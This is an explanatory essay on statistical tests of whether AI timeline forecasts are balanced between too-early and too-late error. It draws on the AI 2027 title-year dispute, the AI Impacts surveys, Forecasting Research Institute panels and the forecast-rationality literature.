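# Testing whether AI timeline forecasts are balanced between early and late error

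## What it means for a forecast to be balanced

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, such as writing all of a company's software or doing any job that a person can do remotely. Academic surveys, forecasting websites, research groups and AI companies all produce them, and governments, funders and people choosing careers plan around them. The estimates differ by decades, and each camp suspects the other of a lean, meaning that its dates tend to be too early or too late. Testing for a lean first requires knowing what a forecast without one would look like.

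Most forecasters spread probability over many dates. These probabilities, including any chance that the event never happens, make up the predictive distribution. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. A forecast is balanced if its stated date is as likely to come before the event as after it. If T is the time of the event and d is the stated date, balance requires P(T < d) = P(T > d) = 1/2, with "never" counting as after d. Statisticians call such an estimate "median-unbiased".

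"Too early" and "too late" describe the forecast, not the event. If a forecaster predicts 2027 and the event happens in 2030, the forecast was too early, even though people would ordinarily say the event was late.

A forecaster who gives a median date considers the event equally likely to happen before or after it. One event cannot show whether the date was in fact balanced, because the event would fall on one side even if it were. A tendency to predict too early or too late shows up only across many forecasts.

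### Calibration, accuracy and width

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Balance requires this only at the 50% level. A forecaster who is calibrated at every level is therefore balanced, but a balanced forecaster may be badly calibrated at every other level. For example, only 75% of the events they call 95% certain may happen. Balance can also result from errors that cancel. A forecaster whose dates are too early for every robotics milestone and too late for every mathematics milestone may be balanced overall while being strongly biased in both fields.

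Balance is separate from accuracy. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin for each milestone and answers "tomorrow" for heads and "in a thousand years" for tails. Almost every "tomorrow" is too early and almost every "thousand years" is too late, so the record is balanced, but the forecasts are useless. A forecaster who is always exactly one month too early has a completely unbalanced record, but those forecasts would be very useful to a planner, who could correct them by adding a month.

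A balanced forecast can have a narrow or wide range. Two forecasters can share a median of 2032 while one gives an 80% chance to the years 2031 to 2033 and the other gives the same chance to 2027 to 2070. Counting how many events fall on each side of the median cannot distinguish between these forecasters.

Finally, balance depends on how many forecasts are too early and how many are too late, regardless of the size of the errors. If nine forecasts are each one year too early and a tenth forecast is nine years too late, the average error is zero, but the forecasts are still unbalanced because nine of the ten were too early.

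### Mode, median and mean

For a symmetrical bell curve, the most likely value (the mode), the median and the average (the mean) are the same, so it makes no difference which one a forecaster states. Waiting times are rarely symmetrical. An event that has not happened yet cannot come before today but can come decades from now, so the distribution has a long right tail.

The lognormal distribution is a standard model of such a wait. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, and two numbers describe the whole thing: the median m, and a spread σ (sigma) on the logarithmic scale. The mode is m·exp(−σ²) and the mean is m·exp(σ²/2). Take a median of 4 years and a sigma of 1. Three forecasters who hold exactly this belief, and who are right to hold it, could each state a different date:

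| Summary stated | Years from now | Chance of being too early | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Median | 4.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 6.6 | 31% | 69% |

On the logarithmic scale, the mode lies σ² below the median, which is σ standard deviations. With σ = 1, 84% of the bell curve's area lies above that point, which is why the mode is too early 84% of the time. This percentage depends only on the spread, not on the median of 4 years. At σ = 0.5 the mode is too early 69% of the time, and at σ = 1.5 it is too early 93% of the time. So the less a forecaster knows, the more quoting the most likely year biases the forecast toward being too early.

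The example also shows that average error is not a valid test of balance. A forecaster who always states the median of 4 years is perfectly balanced, but the events arrive on average 2.6 years after the stated date because the few very long waits pull the average up. Average error would therefore wrongly suggest a bias toward early dates.

The median copes better than the mean with the chance that the event never happens. Suppose the forecaster keeps the same lognormal for the case in which the event does happen, but gives a 20% chance to never. The mean is then infinite. The median date only moves out, from 4 years to about 5.5. (A forecaster who puts "never" above 50% has no median date at all, and can be balanced only by declining to name one.)

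### The title year of *AI 2027*

The gap between mode and median became the subject of a public dispute over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known AI forecast. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate coding, then AI research, and far surpass humans at every cognitive task by around the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to produce it.

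When the *AI 2027* team began writing, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four futures in five would go more slowly. On that reading, the title year, taken as a forecast, had roughly an 80% chance of being too early, close to the 84% in the lognormal example.

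In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and the press compared its dates with the title. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The story mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, but the headline described the change as a delay.

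The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that news articles compared two different kinds of number. It lists the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror as having compared an old mode with the new model's output at median parameters. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. The articles presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, but by default those dates came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Those are real delays, of about two and a half and three and a half years, but a reader who compared 2034 with 2027 would have seen a delay of seven years. The project concedes that the comparison was "tricky", since it had not reported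 its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

Another summary is "output at median parameters", the single answer a model gives when every input is set to its median. It can differ a good deal from the median date. Suppose a milestone needs two independent stages in succession, each with a constant monthly chance of finishing and a median of two years. Adding the medians gives four years, but the true median of the total is about 4.8 years, because a stage can finish at most two years before its median but can run over by much more. The four-year answer is too early 60% of the time. With ten such stages, the sum of the medians is too early 84% of the time.

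Other readers blamed the title. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) paired it with Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and quoted an OpenAI employee's reply, "bro what." By then the team had added a note to the scenario's foreword saying that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland granted that the name had drawn more attention to the date than the team anticipated, and that some people were annoyed to find it was not the median. He also thought that many readers had rightly come to take an early arrival more seriously, and said that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

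This seems a fair complaint about communication. Most people who hear a year take it for the middle of what the speaker expects, and fewer people see a footnote than a title. But the title is very weak evidence that the authors' forecasts lean early, because their medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario. (Kokotajlo had given 2027 as his median as recently as January 2025, and a scorer can fairly hold him to that earlier forecast.) For the forecasts they held at publication, the dates to score are 2028 and 2031. Those may yet turn out to be too late. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reports that all of its authors now expect AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. If it does, the title will look prescient, even though 2027 was a mode with a one-in-five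 chance of being right.

### Why width matters as well

A forecaster can pass every test of balance and still mislead people about how much anyone knows. In the earlier example, the wait has a median of 4 years and a sigma of 1, so its 80% range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, runs from 1.1 to 14.4 years. An overconfident forecaster who has the median right but believes that sigma is 0.5 will give an 80% range of 2.1 to 7.6 years, which will contain only 48% of events.

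The philosopher Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His main reason is that well-informed people from different fields reach very different dates, so giving a narrow range amounts to claiming that hardly any of them sees the matter more clearly than oneself. He adds that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Many people regard Kokotajlo as the voice of short timelines, but in early 2026 his forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a mode of 2028, a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050. He gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by 2028. Ord's range for transformative AI is wider still, from 3 to 100 years away, with a median of 2038.

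Ord's case is largely about planning. He estimates that Kokotajlo's distribution puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would cover about a third of the possibilities. Suppose, similarly, that a book needs five years to have any influence. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, but an author who looked only at the most alarming date might wrongly abandon it.

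One can accept the broad range and still question some of the conclusions Ord draws from it. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on its dangers, so preparing for early arrival may matter more than the probability of early arrival suggests. A range can also be too wide. Forecasters can avoid looking foolish by widening their 80% ranges until nothing falls outside them, but those ranges are poorly calibrated, since one event in five should fall outside.

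### Date questions, fixed-date questions and resolution

Forecasters can be asked when AI will reach a given milestone (a date question) or what level of performance it will have reached by a given date (a fixed-date question).

The most common measure for questions of this kind is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of eight hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. "When will a model first reach an 80% time horizon of one year?" is a date question, and "What will the longest 80% time horizon be at the end of 2027?" is a fixed-date question.

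As long as the record time horizon can only rise, forecasting when it will reach a given level gives the same information as forecasting its level on a given date. A model has reached a one-year horizon by a given day exactly when the record on that day is at least one year, so the median date for a level and the median level for a date lie on the same curve. A forecaster who states too high a level has therefore also stated too early a date. If horizons double every four months, forecasting twice the true level is equivalent to forecasting a date four months too early.

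Small differences in the estimated doubling time of AI time horizons lead to large differences in the forecast date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimates a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland 4.5 months, both down from 5.5. Going from an eight-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about eight doublings, or about 32 months at Kokotajlo's rate, 36 at Lifland's and 44 at their earlier rate.

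Every forecast needs a resolution, which is a ruling on whether and when the event happened, made under criteria fixed in advance. Forecasts of time horizons are fairly easy to resolve because METR publishes measurements, but the milestones people care about are harder. For example, the AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so a judge would have to guess what it would do. The judge couldn't rely on measured time horizons instead, because it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

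Ord prefers to keep his own milestone loose for a related reason. If forecasters are asked when AI could replace 99% of today's remote jobs, they end up arguing about the last awkward 1%, which has little to do with what they wanted to know. But with a loose milestone, two honest judges may date the same event years apart, so one may score a forecast as too late while the other scores it as too early.

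## How to ask a forecaster for a median date

Few people have a median date in mind before someone asks. A machine-learning researcher may feel sure that AI will one day do her job, and that it won't happen next year, without having worked out the date by which she thinks the chance is 50%. An interviewer has to help her find that date. In surveys about AI, modest changes to the question have moved the answer by decades, so a test of balance picks up errors caused by the question as well as the forecaster's own.

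### Three ways to ask

The most direct way is to ask by what year there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached the milestone. Surveys usually ask for the 10% and 90% years too. Researchers call this fixed-probability wording, because the question sets the probability and the forecaster gives the year. It is quick, and nobody has to calculate the median from other answers. However, the forecaster may take the question to mean "when will this probably happen?" and give her most likely year instead of her median.

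With fixed-year wording, the interviewer names several years and asks for the chance that the event will have happened by each one. (The fixed-date questions described earlier also name a date, but they ask for a level of performance.) Suppose a forecaster gives 20% by 2030, 40% by 2035 and 60% by 2045. Her median lies between 2035 and 2045, and linear interpolation puts it at 2040. If she instead gives 5%, 10% and 25%, her answers don't reach 50%, so any median an analyst reports depends on the curve he uses to extend them. The years on the form may also suggest to her what range is reasonable.

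The slowest way is to offer bets. The interviewer describes two bets with the same prize. One pays if AI reaches the milestone before 2040, and the other pays if AI reaches it later or never. If the forecaster prefers the first bet, she thinks AI will probably reach the milestone before 2040, so the interviewer tries 2034. If she then prefers the second, he tries 2037, and he continues until she doesn't care which bet she gets. That date is her median. He can find her quartiles by splitting each half again, for example by asking whether she would bet on before or after 2032, supposing AI does reach the milestone before 2037. Decision analysts call this bisection. The forecaster never has to state a probability, which helps people who are uncomfortable with probabilities. But the first date offered can anchor her answers, and an error in the median carries over into both quartiles.

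Betting real money on AI can also bias the answer, because someone who expects advanced AI to make everyone rich, or dead, has little use for winnings that arrive afterwards. Suppose a forecaster values money half as much once AI has reached the milestone. She will then be indifferent between betting on "before" and "after" at the date by which she thinks the milestone is twice as likely to have been reached as not. That is her 67% date rather than her median, and if her beliefs are right, it will be too late two times in three. Other real payments have the same flaw, including a penalty proportional to the size of the miss, which would otherwise reward her for stating her median. The bets should probably be imaginary, with the prize used only to help her think about which outcome is more likely.

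Experiments outside AI slightly favour naming a value and asking for its probability. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, had people compare uncertain quantities with a probability wheel, a spinner with a coloured sector. The experimenters either kept the wheel fixed and looked for the matching value of the quantity, or fixed the value and looked for its probability. Fixing the value did slightly but consistently better on accuracy, precision and whether the answers rose in the proper order, and most participants preferred it. This is a reason to include fixed-year questions in a survey, but a small advantage in this kind of experiment can't settle which of two dates for human-level AI, seventeen years apart, is right.

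The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a protocol for interviewing experts. In its quartile method, each expert first gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then the quartiles. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The experts make these judgements privately, then discuss them and try to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. A facilitator can spend hours on a single quantity, which is practical for a group of five forecasters but not for a survey of two thousand people. For AI dates, the facilitator would also need to ask whether the event might never happen, since the highest plausible value may not be a date.

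### Two descriptions of human-level AI

The best evidence on how wording affects AI forecasts comes from the surveys that Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Most were asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group was asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2061 for high-level machine intelligence and 2138 for full automation of labor.

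The gap persisted when AI Impacts repeated the survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these 50% dates:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote that its results "should be out soon" in reply to AlexChalk's forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). But the AI Impacts blog listed no results from the survey in January 2026.

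The order of the dates is even stranger than the size of the gap. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers in all three surveys placed full automation more than sixty years later.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions drew different dates, but they point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate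 may well give a later date for all occupations. Some respondents may also have pictured companies replacing their workers, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility.

The survey's third approach didn't ask for a date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the field had covered in that time. Extending those answers in a straight line gave a median of 19 years from 2023, which is close to the 24 years for "every task" and far from the 93 years for "every occupation". This only roughly supports the earlier date, because the answers concern the respondents' own areas, and no particular share of areas has to reach human level before AI can do everything.

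### Naming the year or naming the probability

Grace's team also randomly assigned half the respondents to fixed-probability questions, which ask for a year, and half to fixed-year questions, which ask for a probability. In 2023, the fixed-probability group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 17 years, while the fixed-year group reached 50% only after 34 years. Each group had more than 800 people, so chance differences between the groups can't plausibly explain the doubling. The same effect had appeared in 2016. The team's regression on that year's answers implies that fixed-probability wording shortened a respondent's median wait by about 29%, after allowing for region, seniority, gender and citations.

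These figures come from curves that the analysts fitted to the survey answers, but the factor of two also appears in the answers themselves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates them for 2023. The median answer for the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 20 years away. The median answer for the chance within 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% only for the 40-year question.

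The fixed-year answers on full automation are harder to use. The latest date on the form was 50 years away, and the median answer for it was 10%. At least half of those respondents therefore put their own median somewhere beyond the end of the form, and the survey's analysts had to extrapolate to find it. (The two wordings roughly agree where they do overlap: people who had to name a year put the 10% point 40 years away.)

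The effect also appears with narrower milestones. Adamczewski reports that the median respondent to the fixed-year question gave a 50% chance of automating retail sales work by 2043. Among those asked for the 50% year instead, only about 15% chose one that late. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reports that researchers in the 2016 survey named 2020 as the year when AI would have a 50% chance of passing an image classification test, but when asked for the chance by 2026, they also said 50%.

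Scott Alexander, who also scored the survey's milestone forecasts, thinks that most respondents had no settled view and formed one on the spot. He compares them with the public in a 2010 poll, in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. This seems to me to describe the effect correctly, but it gives no reason to trust one wording over the other.

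Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which wording to use, so they averaged the results from the two. Until someone settles the question, the choice of wording alone makes the waiting time implied by a survey's median uncertain by about a factor of two. A scorer who finds a smaller bias toward early or late dates can't tell whether it came from the researchers surveyed or from the wording.

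A group's median date also depends on how the answers are combined. The AI Impacts team fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averages the curves, so the published date is where the average probability reaches 50%. The curve has only two adjustable parameters and cannot always pass through all three points, but this has little effect on the median. In the bad fits that Adamczewski examined, the largest error was always at the 10% or 90% point. The averaging method has a larger effect. Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year and to pool the questions about tasks and occupations, which together move the 2023 headline date from 2047 to 2073. He has very low confidence that taking the median is an improvement, and his main advice is to stop summarizing the survey as a single year.

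### Why both dates cannot be balanced

Let T be the number of years from 2023 until high-level machine intelligence arrives. If the 17-year and 34-year dates are both balanced, then P(T < 17) = P(T < 34) = 1/2. That would mean there is no chance of it arriving between 17 and 34 years after 2023, which is implausible.

The size of the resulting lean depends on the spread. Take the lognormal wait from earlier, with a sigma of 1:

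| True median wait | 17-year date | 34-year date |
|---|---|---|
| 17 years | balanced | too late 76% of the time |
| 24 years | too early 64% of the time | too late 64% of the time |
| 34 years | too early 76% of the time | balanced |

The published compromise between the two wordings for 2023 was 24 years. It is balanced if the wordings err by the same factor in opposite directions, but no evidence shows that they do.

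High-level machine intelligence is defined by the tasks machines can do, while full automation is defined by occupations. If doing every task implies being able to do every occupation, the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 can be no greater than the chance of full automation by then. If 2116 is a balanced date for full automation, the chance of full automation by 2047 must be below 50%, unless it cannot happen in the intervening 69 years. The chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 is then also below 50%, so 2047 is too early a date for it. Critics can quote 2047 to show that AI researchers lean early, or 2116 to show the opposite. Adamczewski found that people have mostly quoted the earlier date.

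### When the question assumes that the event happens

Many surveys first ask whether an event will happen by some distant date and then ask when, supposing that it does. The second answer is a conditional median, which is earlier than the forecaster's actual median unless she is certain the event will happen by that date.

For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert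 gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

To remove the supposition, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| Date | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the entries for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057. Someone with these beliefs would see a 60% chance that 2050 is too early. The correction grows quickly as the chance of AGI this century falls. With the same conditional dates and a two-thirds chance, the median would be 2065, and with a chance below 50% there would be no median date before 2100.

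These figures are medians across people, and the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date. In a panel of three, for example, the first expert might be certain that AGI will come and have a median of 2065. The second gives it an 80% chance, with the conditional dates in the table, so her overall median is about 2057. The third gives it only a 40% chance, with a conditional median of 2040, and has no overall median this century. The panel's median probability is 80% and its median conditional date is 2050, as in the real survey, but the median of the three overall dates is 2065. Other combinations would give a date earlier than 2057. The institute could resolve this by calculating each expert's overall median date first and then taking the median across experts.

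Experts on the panel disagree enough for this to matter. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

The question was also less direct than the headline suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. That makes the forecast easier to resolve, but the date could fall some years after AGI arrives. Summaries can easily leave out that distinction, as happened with an earlier question that titotal criticised in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

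### Ranges that are too narrow

Asking for a range as well as a median can reveal overconfidence before any forecast comes due. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to make thirty forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, giving a 90% range for each. One question was what share of the human entrants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but Carlini (2025) found the ranges so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall within more than half of them.

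A crowd's wrong answers to a single question are weak evidence that it is overconfident, because even good forecasters can all fail to foresee the same surprising event. But Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected mass unemployment and among those who thought AI was a fad.

Finding that a crowd's ranges were too narrow doesn't show whether its forecasts leaned early or late, because outcomes can miss narrow ranges equally often on either side. An interviewer can test a forecaster's 90% range with an imaginary bet, asking whether she would rather win if the outcome falls outside the range or if she draws the one red ball from a bag of ten. If she prefers the first bet, her range is too narrow.

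### Checks to put in the questionnaire

Most of these problems are easy to catch while the forecaster can still correct them. The simplest check is on the order of the answers, because the chance that something will have happened by a given year can't fall as the year gets later. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 196 of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gave chances that did fall, and the analysts had to delete those answers. Some people also typed a calendar year such as 2033 into a box meant for a number of years, and others wrote "never" or "infinity", which the analysts replaced with 100 million years. An online form could immediately reject falling chances and calendar years, and offer "never" as an answer.

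A good questionnaire would also do the following:

- Ask for the 50% year, then ask separately for the chance by that year. If the forecaster says 2040 and later gives 2040 a 30% chance, show her both answers and let her choose. Vary which question comes first, so that the survey can still measure the effect of wording.
- Ask for the chance that the event never happens, or doesn't happen this century, before asking for a date. Calculate the unconditional median and read it back to her.
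- Ask about at least one pair of milestones in which reaching the first implies having reached the second, and check that the second does not get the later date.
- Ask what AI can do already. Some of Carlini's readers gave ranges for the programming contest that topped out below the level he thought existing models had probably reached.
- Leave room at the top of the scale. Carlini capped one answer at $3 trillion and regretted it when a good number of people reached the cap.

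A forecaster's answers to a date question and a fixed-date question about the same trend should be consistent. The 2026 panel answered both for METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, the two medians may have come from different people, or many experts may never have compared their two answers. A follow-up question showing each expert the date implied by their end-of-year forecast would have distinguished between these explanations.

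## Incentives and selection that push forecasts one way

A forecaster who knows her median may have good reason to state a different date. Suppose a security team asks her when AI will be able to break into the hospital computers it protects. If her date is too late, the hospitals are exposed until the team catches up, but if it is too early, the team has only finished its work sooner than necessary. She might well choose to give a date earlier than her median.

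### When one error costs more than the other

Let each year of being too late cost a, and each year of being too early cost b. Let F(q) be the probability she gives to the event happening by date q. Now suppose she moves her stated date from q to one day later. If the event comes before q, her forecast was already too late and is now a day worse, which costs a day's worth of a. If the event comes after q, her error shrinks by a day, which saves a day's worth of b. Moving the date pays as long as a·F(q) is smaller than b·(1 − F(q)), so the cheapest date is the one where the two are equal:

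F(q) = b / (a + b)

Equal costs give F(q) = 1/2, which is the median. If being late costs three times as much as being early, F(q) = 1/4, so she states her 25th percentile. Even if her beliefs are exactly right, that date will be too early 75% of the time. For the lognormal wait used earlier, with a median of 4 years and a sigma of 1, the formula gives these dates:

| Cost of a year too late, relative to a year too early | Percentile to state | Years from now | Chance of being too early |
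|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75th | 7.9 | 25% |
| Equal | 50th | 4.0 | 50% |
| Three times | 25th | 2.0 | 75% |
| Nine times | 10th | 1.1 | 90% |

The formula assumes that the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size. If a ten-year error is far more than ten times as bad as a one-year error, the best date also depends on how large the errors are likely to be, and it is no longer at a fixed percentile.

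A forecaster may deliberately give a date earlier or later than her median and still have perfectly calibrated beliefs, but the date will mislead anyone who reads it as her median. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting (2009) shows the problem that arises when forecasters don't know how they will be scored. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the prices and stated the mean each day, while another always said 0.05. The second had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Had the first forecaster known the scoring rule, she would have stated the median instead and reduced her error to 0.86.

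Some people who plan around AI think one error is worse than the other. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *broad timelines*, one contributor argues that work aimed at an early arrival has more leverage, partly because an early arrival is more dangerous. The same contributor gives AI a chance of maybe 25% of fully automating its own research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. If expecting AI too late is three times as bad as expecting it too early by the same amount, that person should plan for two and a half years but still report a median of five. Giving both numbers would let readers who weigh the errors differently choose their own date.

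### Working out the costs from the errors

Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, reverse this reasoning. They assume that a forecaster makes the best use of what she knows, then look for the loss function that would explain her errors. When loss is proportional to the size of the error, the simplest version of their method is a count, because the share of her dates that prove too late estimates b/(a + b). If 5 of her 20 dates were too late and 15 too early, the share is one quarter, and she has forecast as if a date that is too late were three times as bad as one that is too early by the same amount.

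The share of a forecaster's dates that prove too late cannot show on its own that she is irrational, because any share could be explained by the relative weight she gives to early and late errors. To test her, an analyst also needs something she knew when she made each forecast, such as whether her previous date had proved too early. Suppose her weights imply that a quarter of her dates should be too late. If she uses what she knows properly and her weights stay the same, that share should hold whether or not her previous date was too early. If instead half her dates are too late after an early miss and none are otherwise, no single ratio of weights explains both figures, so she must be misusing what she knows or changing her weights between forecasts.

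In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), the same economists, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, applied the approach to a long-running survey of US forecasters. Of the 108 people who had forecast output growth in at least 20 quarters, 90 had predicted too little growth on average. Under the usual assumption that overpredicting and underpredicting are equally bad for the forecaster, close to 30% failed a test of rationality that a rational forecaster should fail only 5% of the time. When the economists allowed one error to be worse than the other, the failure rate fell to about 5%. It was enough for overpredicting growth to be modestly worse than underpredicting it. The economists add that the test is probably quite weak with so few forecasts per person, so some poor forecasters may have passed.

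Passing the test also doesn't show that a forecaster really considers one kind of error worse than the other. Suppose two forecasters face the lognormal wait in the table. The first correctly believes that the median is 4 years, but being late is three times as bad for her as being early, so she says 2.0. The second considers both errors equally bad and wrongly believes that the median is 2.0 years. They state the same date every time and are too early 75% of the time, so no analysis of their errors could tell them apart. A third forecaster shares the second one's mistaken belief but considers being early much worse than being late, so she states her 75th percentile, 4.0 years, and her errors are balanced. Elliott and colleagues prove that a forecaster can similarly use information badly and still pass the standard tests if the weights she puts on early and late errors happen to offset the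 mistake.

The easiest remedy is to ask each forecaster for the probability that the event will happen by her stated date. The first would say 25%, the second 50% and the third 75%. Without those answers, an analyst has to rely on other assumptions. *Testable implications of forecast optimality* (Patton and Timmermann, 2005) derives tests that work when the forecaster's loss function is unknown, but only by restricting how the forecast quantity can behave. Those restrictions may be reasonable for quarterly growth, but they are much harder to defend for AI milestones, which are few and unlike one another.

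### Who forecasts, and which forecasts get noticed

A collection of forecasts can be biased toward early or late dates even if every forecaster states an honest median. People who expect machines to match humans soon are more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to work on artificial general intelligence. Most published forecasts come from people in these two fields. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, this selection probably makes expert forecasts too early, perhaps by decades.

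The evidence comes from public predictions collected by two researchers whom the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, commissioned. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of that collection, the median predicted date in statements made since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers, and 2101 among the six people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts treats the gaps as a probable upper limit on the bias, because expertise might explain part of them. That limit is unreliable, because if learning about AI makes people expect it later than they otherwise would, the gap between the groups understates the effect of selection. It is also possible that the AGI researchers' earlier dates are correct.

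Publication adds a second filter, because someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others have no need to, so a collector who goes through the books will find only early dates. The MIRI collection had the same flaw at first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The collectors recorded a prediction for Kurzweil but none for Kapor.

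Surveys should suffer less from this selection effect, because respondents did not choose the topic. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three surveys gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one gave a date 2 years earlier, and three fell within the statements' range. AI Impacts estimates the effect of publication at less than a decade. Older forecasts show a similar difference between statements and surveys. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that all six recorded statements from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the collection's median of 30 years, but a larger survey from the early period was not unusually optimistic.

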